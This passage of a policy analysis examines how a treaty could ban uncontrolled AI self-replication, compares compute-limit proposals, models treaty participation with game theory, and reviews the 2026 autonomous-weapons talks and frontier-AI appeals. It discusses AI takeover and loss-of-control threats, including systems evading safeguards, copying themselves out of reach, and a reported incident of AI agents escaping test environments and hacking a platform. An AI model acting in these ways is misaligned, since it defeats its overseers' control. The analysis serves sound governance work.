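Some of the London experts would rather ask courts to apply the existing conventions on biological and chemical weapons to AI than write a new biological ban, because a newly negotiated text might be weaker. This approach also avoids the risk of reopening what states have already agreed. But those conventions were written for states and weapons programmes, and a court might take years to decide what they require of a company that releases a chatbot.

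Surveillance is the opposite case from nuclear launch. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, so the principle appears to have universal support. But a treaty ban would restrict police and intelligence work, and governments that adopted the recommendation could well refuse to be bound. Of the candidate prohibitions, this one is the most likely to require states to change what they already do, so it is a poor choice for a first list that needs both the United States and China.

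The survey of twenty middle powers found that negotiators would struggle to find existing national practice to draw on in the areas where harm could be most severe. Treaty duties in those areas would therefore add to the law in many countries, though the absence of a law does not show that anyone there intends to do what the treaty would forbid.

### Writing the ban on self-replication

Uncontrolled self-replication is a good example for drafting because it does comparatively well on all four tests. The OECD post also singles it out as easier to define than power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions.

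The IDAIS line on copying and self-improvement addresses AI systems, which cannot join a treaty, so the drafters have to turn it into duties for governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides a useful model, because its draft text pairs each party's own duty with a duty to stop everyone else under its jurisdiction. Applied to self-replication, that gives a first attempt:

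> No Party shall develop or release an AI system that can copy or improve itself without human approval. Each Party shall prohibit and prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from developing or releasing such a system.

Almost every important word causes trouble.

An article banning AI systems that "can" copy themselves would be too broad. An agent that can run commands and access the file containing its own weights can copy that file, so the article, read literally, might outlaw many ordinary agents that have never copied themselves. A government safety institute would also breach it by building such a system to study the danger. Banning only the act of copying would be too narrow, because the copies might be impossible to retrieve by the time a breach occurred. The nudification ban suggests a compromise of forbidding systems built to copy themselves and requiring reasonable safeguards in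 all others.

The word "copy" is both too broad and too narrow for a prohibition. Cloud services automatically start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and nobody wants a treaty to stop that. But a system could evade a ban on exact copies by creating a slightly different successor. The IDAIS scientists anticipated this and extended their red line to new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

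Of all the words in the ban, "improve" would require the United States and China to give up the most. The London experts noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI systems, and that any limit on such a gradual process would look arbitrary. The safest course for a first treaty is to leave self-improvement for a separate article. More governments could then accept the ban, but it would no longer cover self-improvement, which the IDAIS scientists specifically wanted to stop.

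"Human approval" doesn't specify which human must approve. A criminal could approve the copying, or a user could do so by clicking through a long list of terms. Permission should come from whoever has the right to control the computer that receives the copy. Even then, someone could rent thousands of servers and let a system spread across them with the owners' consent until nobody could keep track of it. The article therefore needs to cover copies that the operator cannot find and stop. The Global Call's examples include a related ban on systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control.

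"Release" doesn't cover earlier dangers, such as a system escaping from a laboratory or a thief stealing its weights. It is unclear whether "within its jurisdiction" covers a company that trains a system at home and launches it from a server abroad. The text also doesn't mention armed forces or intelligence agencies. The London experts expected governments to cite national security when red lines on loss of control became inconvenient, so the drafters should rule out that argument in advance.

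Finally, no government can literally "prevent" every private breach, because a determined criminal may succeed anywhere. The due-diligence standard that the International Court of Justice applied to climate duties is more workable, because it asks only for reasonable measures. A second attempt could read as follows:

> No Party shall run, supply or release an AI system that is built to replicate without control or that lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. This duty applies to all public bodies, including armed forces and intelligence services. Each Party shall prohibit the same conduct by anyone on its territory and by its nationals and companies abroad, and shall take all reasonable measures to prevent that conduct, including criminal penalties, testing before release and protection of model weights. An AI system replicates without control if it causes a working copy of itself,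 or another AI system of similar or greater ability, to run (a) on a computer whose lawful controller has not specifically agreed to this, or (b) where the system's operator cannot promptly find and stop it. A Party may permit tests on computers isolated from outside networks if it notifies the treaty's technical body in advance. The technical body shall publish the safeguards it considers reasonable and review them every year.

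Cloud services now fall outside the ban, because the server owner has agreed to the copies and the operator can switch them off. Copies on the rented servers fall within it as soon as the operator loses track of them. The invented treaty's one-line prohibition, on systems that copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission, would have missed those copies.

The article still has gaps. A system might plant a weaker version of itself that grows stronger later, which paragraph 3 would not catch at first. A government could describe a weapons project as an isolated test. The article's effect depends most on how "reasonable" is interpreted. The OECD post concludes that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will never cross a given red line. If reasonable safeguards required proof, the article would therefore ban most current models, but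 if they only required passing a set of tests, a system could pass and still misbehave when a user found the right trick. Users can also remove the safeguards from models whose weights are published, so a strict technical body could effectively end the open release of the most capable models. Governments that favour open release would want to know this before ratifying.

That gives the technical body a great deal of power. Under the superintelligence draft, the head of its technical body can tighten certain limits immediately if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The same arrangement could keep the definition of reasonable safeguards up to date without letting officials rewrite the treaty, though other parties might resent having no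 vote.

### Would a short list miss the main danger?

*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for red lines, concedes that some could do more harm than good. It gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was afraid to publish. Caution was reasonable at the time, but banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. The agenda therefore recommends concentrating on severe international risks. Many of the London experts worried instead that red lines would be purely symbolic unless someone could verify compliance.

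Critics of a short list think that even well-written bans on a few uses and behaviours would not address the greatest danger, and they propose much more extensive binding rules.

The superintelligence draft is the most demanding example. Its authors, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, though it might be terrible. They most fear a system far more capable than people that pursues its own aims and permanently takes control. A ban on particular behaviour would come too late to stop such a system, which might be able to evade any safeguard. Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they want to stop development well before the danger point.

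Their draft has to make that aim enforceable. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. The operative rules therefore use quantities that inspectors can measure:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as some medical systems |
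| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |
| Training with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

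If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the draft treats this as an attempt to build superintelligence, so other parties would not have to prove what the developer intended. This is a clever answer to the definition problem, and drafters of a shorter list could use it too. For example, they could presume that any system released without the required tests lacked reasonable safeguards.

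Limits on computing would not work for long on their own, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in just over two years and fall below the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the difficulty of checking what researchers are working on.

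This floor's results on the four tests are almost the reverse of those for the ban on automated nuclear launch. It would forbid a great deal that companies are doing now, and its numerical limits are comparatively easy to define, but it would require the United States and China to give up more than any other candidate would. Some models available in 2025 used more computing than the strict limit allows, including DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The proposal accepts that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, but argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders once they understand the risk.

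Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic conditional treaty, associated with the Existential Risk Observatory. Developers could continue developing models above a computing threshold, but auditors would examine their models, security and risk management. If a public AI safety institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. A state that doubts the danger might accept this more readily than a ban, because its developers would have to pause only if an audit went badly.

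The compromise moves the hardest decision from the treaty text to the auditors. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that methods for evaluating AI are immature, and quote the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty would therefore need a rule for uncertain results and a way to resolve disagreements. An American institute and a Chinese one might reach opposite conclusions about similar models, and each would have reason to be lenient towards its own country's companies.

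Experts also disagree on where to set such a threshold. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulation at between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Stauffacher's narrow core would start at 10<sup>26</sup> or more. The lesson of GPT-2 applies here too, since a low threshold can burden models that later prove harmless, while a high one may miss a dangerous system that needed less computing than expected.

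Supporters of a short list reply that governments can agree on it sooner and lengthen it later. The organisers of the Global Call describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. Even the superintelligence draft comes with a staged plan that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Expert participants in the London discussion broadly preferred to work through existing coalitions, procurement rules and national laws before attempting an ambitious treaty.

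Whether a short list is enough depends largely on where the danger comes from. A few well-chosen bans could prevent much of the harm if the worst outcomes would follow from identifiable acts, such as releasing a self-copying system or helping someone make a pathogen. But if those outcomes would follow from the existence of a sufficiently capable system, only limits on development would address them, and negotiating easier bans first could delay those limits. Even then, a short list could set up the technical body and the habits of inspection that a stricter treaty would need, though it might also give governments an excuse to stop there.

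Efforts to add prohibitions to such lists have had mixed results. The EU added its nudification ban about two years after adopting the AI Act, and the new rule applied less than nine months after member states first proposed it. But EU institutions can bind all member states by such a law, whereas a new treaty duty normally needs each state's consent. Governments added a ban on blinding laser weapons to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons in 1995. But the convention's talks on autonomous weapons are in their 14th year, and in November 2026 governments agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

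An AI treaty could make later prohibitions more likely by naming their subjects at the outset, as Villalobos and Maas suggest for protocols, and by setting a deadline for negotiations on self-improvement and large training runs. Governments would have to meet by then, but they could still fail to agree. The United States or China could reject the added prohibitions and remain bound only by the original ones.

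## What makes states join a treaty with a binding floor

A government that dislikes a prohibition can stay out of the treaty. Drafters of a binding floor therefore face the same trade-off climate negotiators did, between how much a treaty requires and how many states join.

### Why a good compliance record can mislead

In the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars observed that states generally keep their treaty commitments, although nobody does much to punish those that don't. They inferred that most violations result from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected change, and that advice and discussion work better than sanctions.

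Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties despite little enforcement, but not that enforcement is therefore unimportant. Governments choose which treaties to write, so they can avoid any that would tempt them to cheat. The paper compares this to a school official who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and finds equally few, but she hasn't checked whether her orchestras switched to easier music.

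A treaty's depth is how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise do. Deeper treaties are harder to keep. SALT II, an American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, left room for nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%, so it barely changed either side's plans. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. To deter cheating on a 5% cut, each has to threaten two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

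Those figures depend on the gains from trade that the model assumes. The START treaty is a partial counterexample, because it cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without an enforcement provision. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was disappearing at the time, which makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaty.

Their warning applies to the only binding AI treaty adopted so far, the Council of Europe's convention. Villalobos and Maas judge that it mostly repeats duties that states already have, and that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed. Even if its parties one day report excellent compliance, that would be little evidence that they would keep a ban that required them to give something up.

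### Why different commitments make joining easier

In a 1998 paper, the same three political scientists argued that treaties that start with a few keen members tend to become deeper than those that start large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this follows only if every member must adopt the same policy. For example, suppose the members of a treaty vote on one pollution limit for all of them, and eleven states, ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, could join. The sixth state's preferred limit wins if all eleven join, but the third state's stricter limit wins if only the cleanest five do.

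In Gilligan's model, each state can negotiate a separate limit. His example has five states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes the treaty and gets considerably better terms than the other three.

| | Proposer | Each of the other three cleaner states | Fifth state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
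| Treaty among the four | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty among all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The fifth state wants a generous limit for itself but not for its neighbours. Once it agrees to cut a little, three of the others are willing to cut much more in return.

The example conveniently assumes that no treaty takes effect if any invited state refuses. The fifth state would be better off staying out while the others cut, but this rule removes that option. Gilligan therefore shows that a reluctant member need not weaken everyone else's commitments, but not that it would join a real treaty, which could take effect without it.

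Gilligan's argument supports the pledge layer of a two-layer AI treaty. Country A can promise outside testing of every large model while Country C promises to open a contact point, and neither promise weakens the other. The floor, however, has the same wording for every party. If the United States or China rejects a prohibition, negotiators have to drop it, loosen it for everyone or go ahead without that state. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off persists where states must share one policy, as in Europe's monetary union.

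Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that identical terms also waste incentives, because states that find compliance easy get the same deal as states that find it difficult. Separate side deals solve this, but each one takes time to negotiate.

Researchers disagree about how general the trade-off between depth and participation is. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, find the idea too simple because depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects the first trade agreement within a large group, whose members want different things, but not the follow-up agreements. By that argument, a first AI treaty would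 be harder to reach than later ones because it would face the trade-off.

### A treaty among twenty identical states

Even a state that likes a treaty may prefer to let others carry the burden. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, set out a simple model of this problem. Suppose there are twenty identical states. Each gains 1 from every state that complies with the treaty, including itself, and complying costs 3.5. If *k* states comply, the payoffs are:

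member's payoff = *k* − 3.5

outsider's payoff = *k*

A state acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so without a treaty no state complies and each gets 0. Treaty members decide together and comply only if that makes them better off as a group.

| Members | Each member gets by complying | Each outsider gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | The members would do better to stop complying |
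| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Nobody wants to leave or join |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | Any member would do better to leave |
| 20 | 16.5 | – | Any member would do better to leave |

With four members, none gains by leaving, because the other three would stop complying and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. A fifth state has no reason to join, since its payoff would drop from 4 to 1.5. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to gain, which is 3.5 here. Together the twenty states get 66, a fifth of the 330 they would get if all complied.

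If the cost of complying rises to 19.5, all twenty states join, because even nineteen would lose by complying. But each gains only 0.5, for a world total of 10. Barrett concluded that nearly universal treaties are possible mainly where cooperation adds little. If complying cost less than 1, every state would do it without a treaty. He placed the ozone treaty close to this case, since industrial countries had reason to ban the chemicals even if nobody else did. Most governments are probably in the same position on automated nuclear launch.

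Barrett assumed in this version that members always comply, and still only four states joined the treaty. So making the prohibitions legally binding doesn't solve the participation problem. Dropping the assumption that states are identical doesn't help much either. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) studied a related model with two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that any stable coalition was very small.

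### Adapting the model to AI

Advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so the actions of these two leaders matter far more than those of the other eighteen states. Suppose each leader's compliance is worth 3 to every state, and the leader still gives up 3.5 to comply. The first row of the table shows what one leader gets.

| | Both comply | It complies alone | Only its rival complies | Neither complies |
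|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Cost depends on the rival | 4 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| As above, with an advantage for a lone violator | 4 | −3 | 5 | 0 |

With a fixed cost, each leader would prefer its rival to comply alone. But if the treaty takes effect only when both join, a leader that refuses gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2.5. Barrett found that two states can always sustain cooperation this way. The other eighteen states get 6 each without complying themselves, which is harmless if they have no dangerous systems to give up.

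A fixed burden of compliance is unrealistic for rivals, because giving up a capability hurts more if the other side keeps it. In the second row, the burden is 2 if both leaders comply and 6 if only one does. Neither leader then gains by cheating on a compliant rival, since it would get 3 instead of 4. But a leader that complies alone loses 3, so it should comply only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will.

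The third row adds a bonus of 2 for a leader that breaks the ban while its rival respects it. Both leaders still prefer a working treaty to none, but each would now gain by cheating in secret, so the treaty would need strong inspection and penalties.

Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about which row applies. A government gains little by releasing a system that copies itself without control, so a ban on doing so probably belongs in the second row. Limits on training belong in the third row if leaders expect more powerful AI to bring a lasting military advantage. Someone who expects that AI to escape its makers' control would put the payoff for a lone violator far below zero.

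In the original model, each additional member also does the same amount of good. For some AI dangers, a single violator could ruin everyone's efforts, for example by releasing a system that spreads worldwide. Suppose that all twenty states could cause the harm, and that each gains 20 if all of them comply and nothing otherwise. Complying still costs 3.5. If nineteen comply, the last state gets 16.5 by joining them and 0 by refusing, so it should join. But for complying to be worthwhile, a state would need to be about 91% confident that each of the others would comply. At 90%, the chance that all nineteen comply is 13.5%, which makes the expected gain 2.7, less than the cost of 3.5.

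Governments would also have to know roughly where the danger begins. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that treaties can easily keep countries away from a catastrophic threshold if they know where it is and the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change this result, but uncertainty about the threshold normally makes coordination collapse. Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues (2020), in *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions*, confirmed that thresholds can hold large coalitions together even among unequal countries. For AI, the proposed computing limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so this source of cooperation is weak. A ban on an identifiable act, such as letting AI order a nuclear launch, avoids this problem because it requires no estimate of a threshold.

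### Pressure and rewards

**Entry-into-force rules** can make a treaty depend on each state's decision to join. If the treaty among twenty identical states took effect only when all had ratified, a state that refused would get 0 instead of the 16.5 it would get by joining. But the others might not stick to the rule, because once nineteen had ratified, they could get 15.5 each by going ahead without the last state, which would then get 19. The rule is more believable with two AI leaders and a fixed cost, because neither leader would want to be bound alone.

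The Paris Agreement needed ratification by 55 states that together produced 55% of global emissions, and it met both conditions in under ten months. The emissions threshold kept the agreement from taking effect with only small emitters, but it made no single state essential. The United States and China accounted for about 38% of emissions on the official list, so the agreement could have taken effect without both of them. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests instead requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force. The United States and China signed but did not ratify it, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

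An AI treaty could name only the United States and China as states that must ratify it before it takes effect, but either could still block it. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America offers a partial remedy, since it let a state waive the conditions for taking effect and be bound immediately. Willing governments could accept the AI prohibitions in the same way while the United States and China decided whether to ratify.

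**Limits on market access** penalize states that stay outside. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-parties in the chemicals it controlled, and Barrett sees the lack of such a deterrent as a crucial weakness of the Kyoto Protocol. Suppose that, in the twenty-state treaty, each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.2. With twelve members, an outsider gets 9.6 and would get 9.5 by joining. With thirteen, it gets 10.4 and would get 10.5 by joining. So no state joins until there are thirteen members, and then all the rest do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise found that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which states do well only if enough of them expect the others to join.

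Trade pressure would work badly against the AI leaders, because most countries rely on American or Chinese models and chips and would hurt themselves by refusing them. A threat to restrict trade is more believable against a small state that hopes to attract companies fleeing the prohibitions. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions were also partly meant to stop production from moving to non-members.

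**Benefits reserved for members** reward states for joining. According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus suggested a climate club whose members would give each other trade benefits. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund that pays members back according to how far they cut emissions, to encourage them to join, stay and comply. An AI treaty could offer its members computing power or help with testing models.

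Members might share such benefits with an outsider if it is important enough. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its parties access to civilian nuclear technology, but in 2008 the main suppliers agreed to allow civilian nuclear exports to India, which had never joined. Some benefits are also dangerous to withhold. If members discovered a flaw that let AI systems escape human control, not telling outsiders about it would put members at risk too.

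**Assistance and pledges** can persuade a state to join. With four members in the twenty-state treaty, a fifth loses 2.5 by joining, but the others gain 1 each. The four members could pay it 2.5 and still come out ahead. But each of the four would then get only about 0.9 and could get 4 by leaving, so the payments work only if the original members are firmly committed to staying. For AI, money would be most useful to governments that support the prohibitions but lack the staff to enforce them. It would probably do little to influence the United States or China.

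Country A could also offer a pledge, for example to build a testing centre for Country C if it accepts the floor. But the treaty sets no penalty for breaking a pledge, so Country C might accept the floor and receive nothing in return. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines a similar bargain, in which countries promise to match each other's emission cuts. In its model, if countries can break those promises freely, the outcome is the same as with no agreement. Anything a government offers in exchange for another country's acceptance of the floor should therefore be binding, even if the rest of its schedule is voluntary.

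### Letting states accept less

A **reservation** is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a provision's effect on itself. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they defeat its object and purpose. Reservations could bring in a government that objects to one detail, but they could also leave the binding prohibitions with little effect. If the United States exempted its intelligence agencies from the ban on uncontrolled self-replication, China could rely on the same exemption in its dealings with the United States, though it would still be fully bound toward the other parties.

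The treaty could forbid reservations to its prohibitions, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. But a government that objects to a provision could still write an exception into its own law. The American law that implements the convention, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. If negotiators know that a government will insist on an exception, they may do better to write a narrow one into the treaty, where everyone can see it.

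A **menu of core articles** lets each state choose part of the floor. The European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty on rights such as housing and fair pay, uses such a menu. Under the 1996 version, a party must accept at least six of nine core articles, and at least 16 articles or 63 numbered paragraphs in total. It can accept more later. Most Council members have joined either this version or the earlier one.

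Letting states choose which articles bind them would be risky for AI prohibitions. Two states that each choose six of nine articles may have only three in common, and if three states each leave out a different three, no article binds them all. Governments would also tend to choose the duties they already meet, and the United States and China could each reject whichever ban constrained it most. Choice would suit the subjects on which states make pledges, perhaps with a minimum number for each government to cover, but the prohibitions would need to bind every party.

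### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional weapons from pistols to warships, is the closest working example of a treaty that combines absolute prohibitions with national judgement. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations. It also forbids a transfer if the state knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

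If Article 6 doesn't rule out an export, Article 7 requires the government to assess the risk that the weapons could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human-rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The government must consider ways to reduce that risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. Because every party must make this assessment but reaches its own verdict, Article 7 is stricter than a pledge but leaves more room for judgement than a ban.

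Much of the floor repeated existing obligations, since states already had to respect UN embargoes and their other treaties. The ban on arming war criminals depends on what the exporting government knows. Article 7 also added little for EU members, which already assessed exports under binding common criteria adopted in 2008. According to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*, these countries account for about a quarter of the global arms trade.

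The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. It entered into force in December 2014 after 50 ratifications and now has 118 parties, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty status*. No particular exporter had to be among the 50. The table combines the treaty's membership with export shares from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in Al Defaiya's *SIPRI* (2026).

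| Exporter | Share of major arms exports, 2021–25 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | Signed in 2013, never ratified |
| France | 9.8% | Party |
| Russia | 6.8% | Never signed |
| Germany | 5.7% | Party |
| China | 5.6% | Party since 2020 |

About three-fifths of the world's states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), but the United States and Russia together account for 49% of major arms exports. The United States told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). A Russian diplomat said in October 2026 that Russia had no plans to join or attend the treaty's official events, according to RT's *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026). Italy, the United Kingdom, Spain and South Korea are parties. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates have signed but not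 ratified, and India has done neither.

The American refusal counts against the idea that treaties attract members by requiring little of them. The Obama administration had told the Senate that the United States could comply without changing its laws or practice. Gun-rights groups opposed the treaty anyway, and President Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting that he was rejecting it. A government may object to being bound at all, even to do what it already does. A binding floor for AI that matched current American policy could meet the same resistance.

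China's decision is more encouraging. It abstained in the 2013 vote but joined seven years later, after the United States had withdrawn its support. Article 7 probably made joining easier, because it lets Beijing make its own assessments. But joining has not guaranteed openness. Only 46 parties filed their reports for 2025 on time, according to Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026) lists China and Germany among those that did not.

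An AI treaty could borrow this structure by placing a duty to assess risk between its binding prohibitions and its self-set pledges. Each party would have to assess every highly capable model before its developers released or exported it, and block the release or export if serious danger remained. Governments might accept this more readily than a longer list of bans because they would make each decision themselves. But they could also approve their own companies' models too easily, as states can with arms exports.

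The arms treaty's threshold for entering into force would be harder to copy. Even without the United States and Russia, that treaty covers France, Germany and China, which together supply about a fifth of major arms exports. An AI treaty that took effect after any 50 ratifications could bind mostly states with no advanced developers. Starting early would be worthwhile if it helped those governments prepare to enforce the prohibitions, or if one of the two leading AI countries joined later, as China did with the arms treaty, but the treaty would not protect anyone from a dangerous system built in a country that stayed out.

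## Which states would accept a floor on AI

Nobody has formally proposed a short list of binding AI prohibitions, so no government has yet had to accept or refuse one. But in 2026 governments had to decide whether to support related texts on autonomous weapons, the most capable AI models and military uses of AI. Their choices are the best available evidence of which states might join, but they have to be read alongside what each text required, because a leader who gives up very little by urging companies to test their models may still refuse to ratify a ban.

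### The autonomous weapons talks

The closest trial of such a floor took place in Geneva in November 2026. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, spent a week arguing over whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human approval. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone does not count if its operator decides when to fire, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

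Supporters of new rules mostly favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that directly target people, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross has suggested limits on the type of target and on where and how long they operate, along with a human supervisor who can step in. Under this approach, a warship could keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but an army could not use a drone to hunt for people who match a stored profile.

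The second tier of the two-tier approach consists of restrictions that would be the same for every party, whereas the two-layer design would let each government write its own pledges. The two-tier approach is closer to the Arms Trade Treaty, which bans some exports and requires every party to assess the others. The Geneva talks therefore offer some evidence about whether states will accept prohibitions, but not about whether they would make useful pledges.

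Before the Geneva conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open talks on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. This number is lower than 163 partly because only 128 states belong to the convention. Some governments may also be more willing to vote for a resolution in New York than to press for the treaty itself.

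The United States, Russia and Israel resisted. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots*. The convention decides by consensus, so any party could have blocked an agreement. The negotiators settled on two years of further work, in which experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate one.

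The outcome is a strong reason not to put autonomous weapons on a first list of AI prohibitions. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the same forum had failed in December 2021, again because of resistance from Russia, the United States and others. President Biden's delegation also preferred a non-binding text, so American reluctance to accept binding rules on these weapons predates the present administration and could well outlast it.

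The Geneva result is weaker evidence about other prohibitions. Armies are already adding autonomous functions to their weapons and expect to gain from them, whereas no government is known to want an AI system that copies itself out of control. The consensus rule also let a few objectors decide the outcome. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV noted that any deal reached by consensus is likely to contain only what every country can accept. Negotiators could take an AI treaty to a forum that votes, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did, but states that lost the vote would not have to ratify the treaty.

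China's position is harder to classify than the American or the Russian one. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, China supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all these traits, so China can support a ban in principle while leaving almost everything that armies are developing outside it. A treaty with that definition would constrain states very little.

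### Two appeals about the most capable models

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident helped put loss of control on the agenda when world leaders met at the UN in September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

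On 21 September, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal about frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time. The official text, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
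- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

None of these is a prohibition. The signatories also state that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they do not define control or name anything that would violate it. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements. The signatories have so far agreed only to explore whether to create an institution for AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders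 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text neither sets the thresholds nor establishes a testing regime.

The hypothetical treaty leaves testing and incident reporting to each country's own schedule of pledges. Support for the September appeal is therefore better evidence that a government would file a pledge than that it would accept a ban. It still shows which governments are willing to discuss an international body that might later verify a ban.

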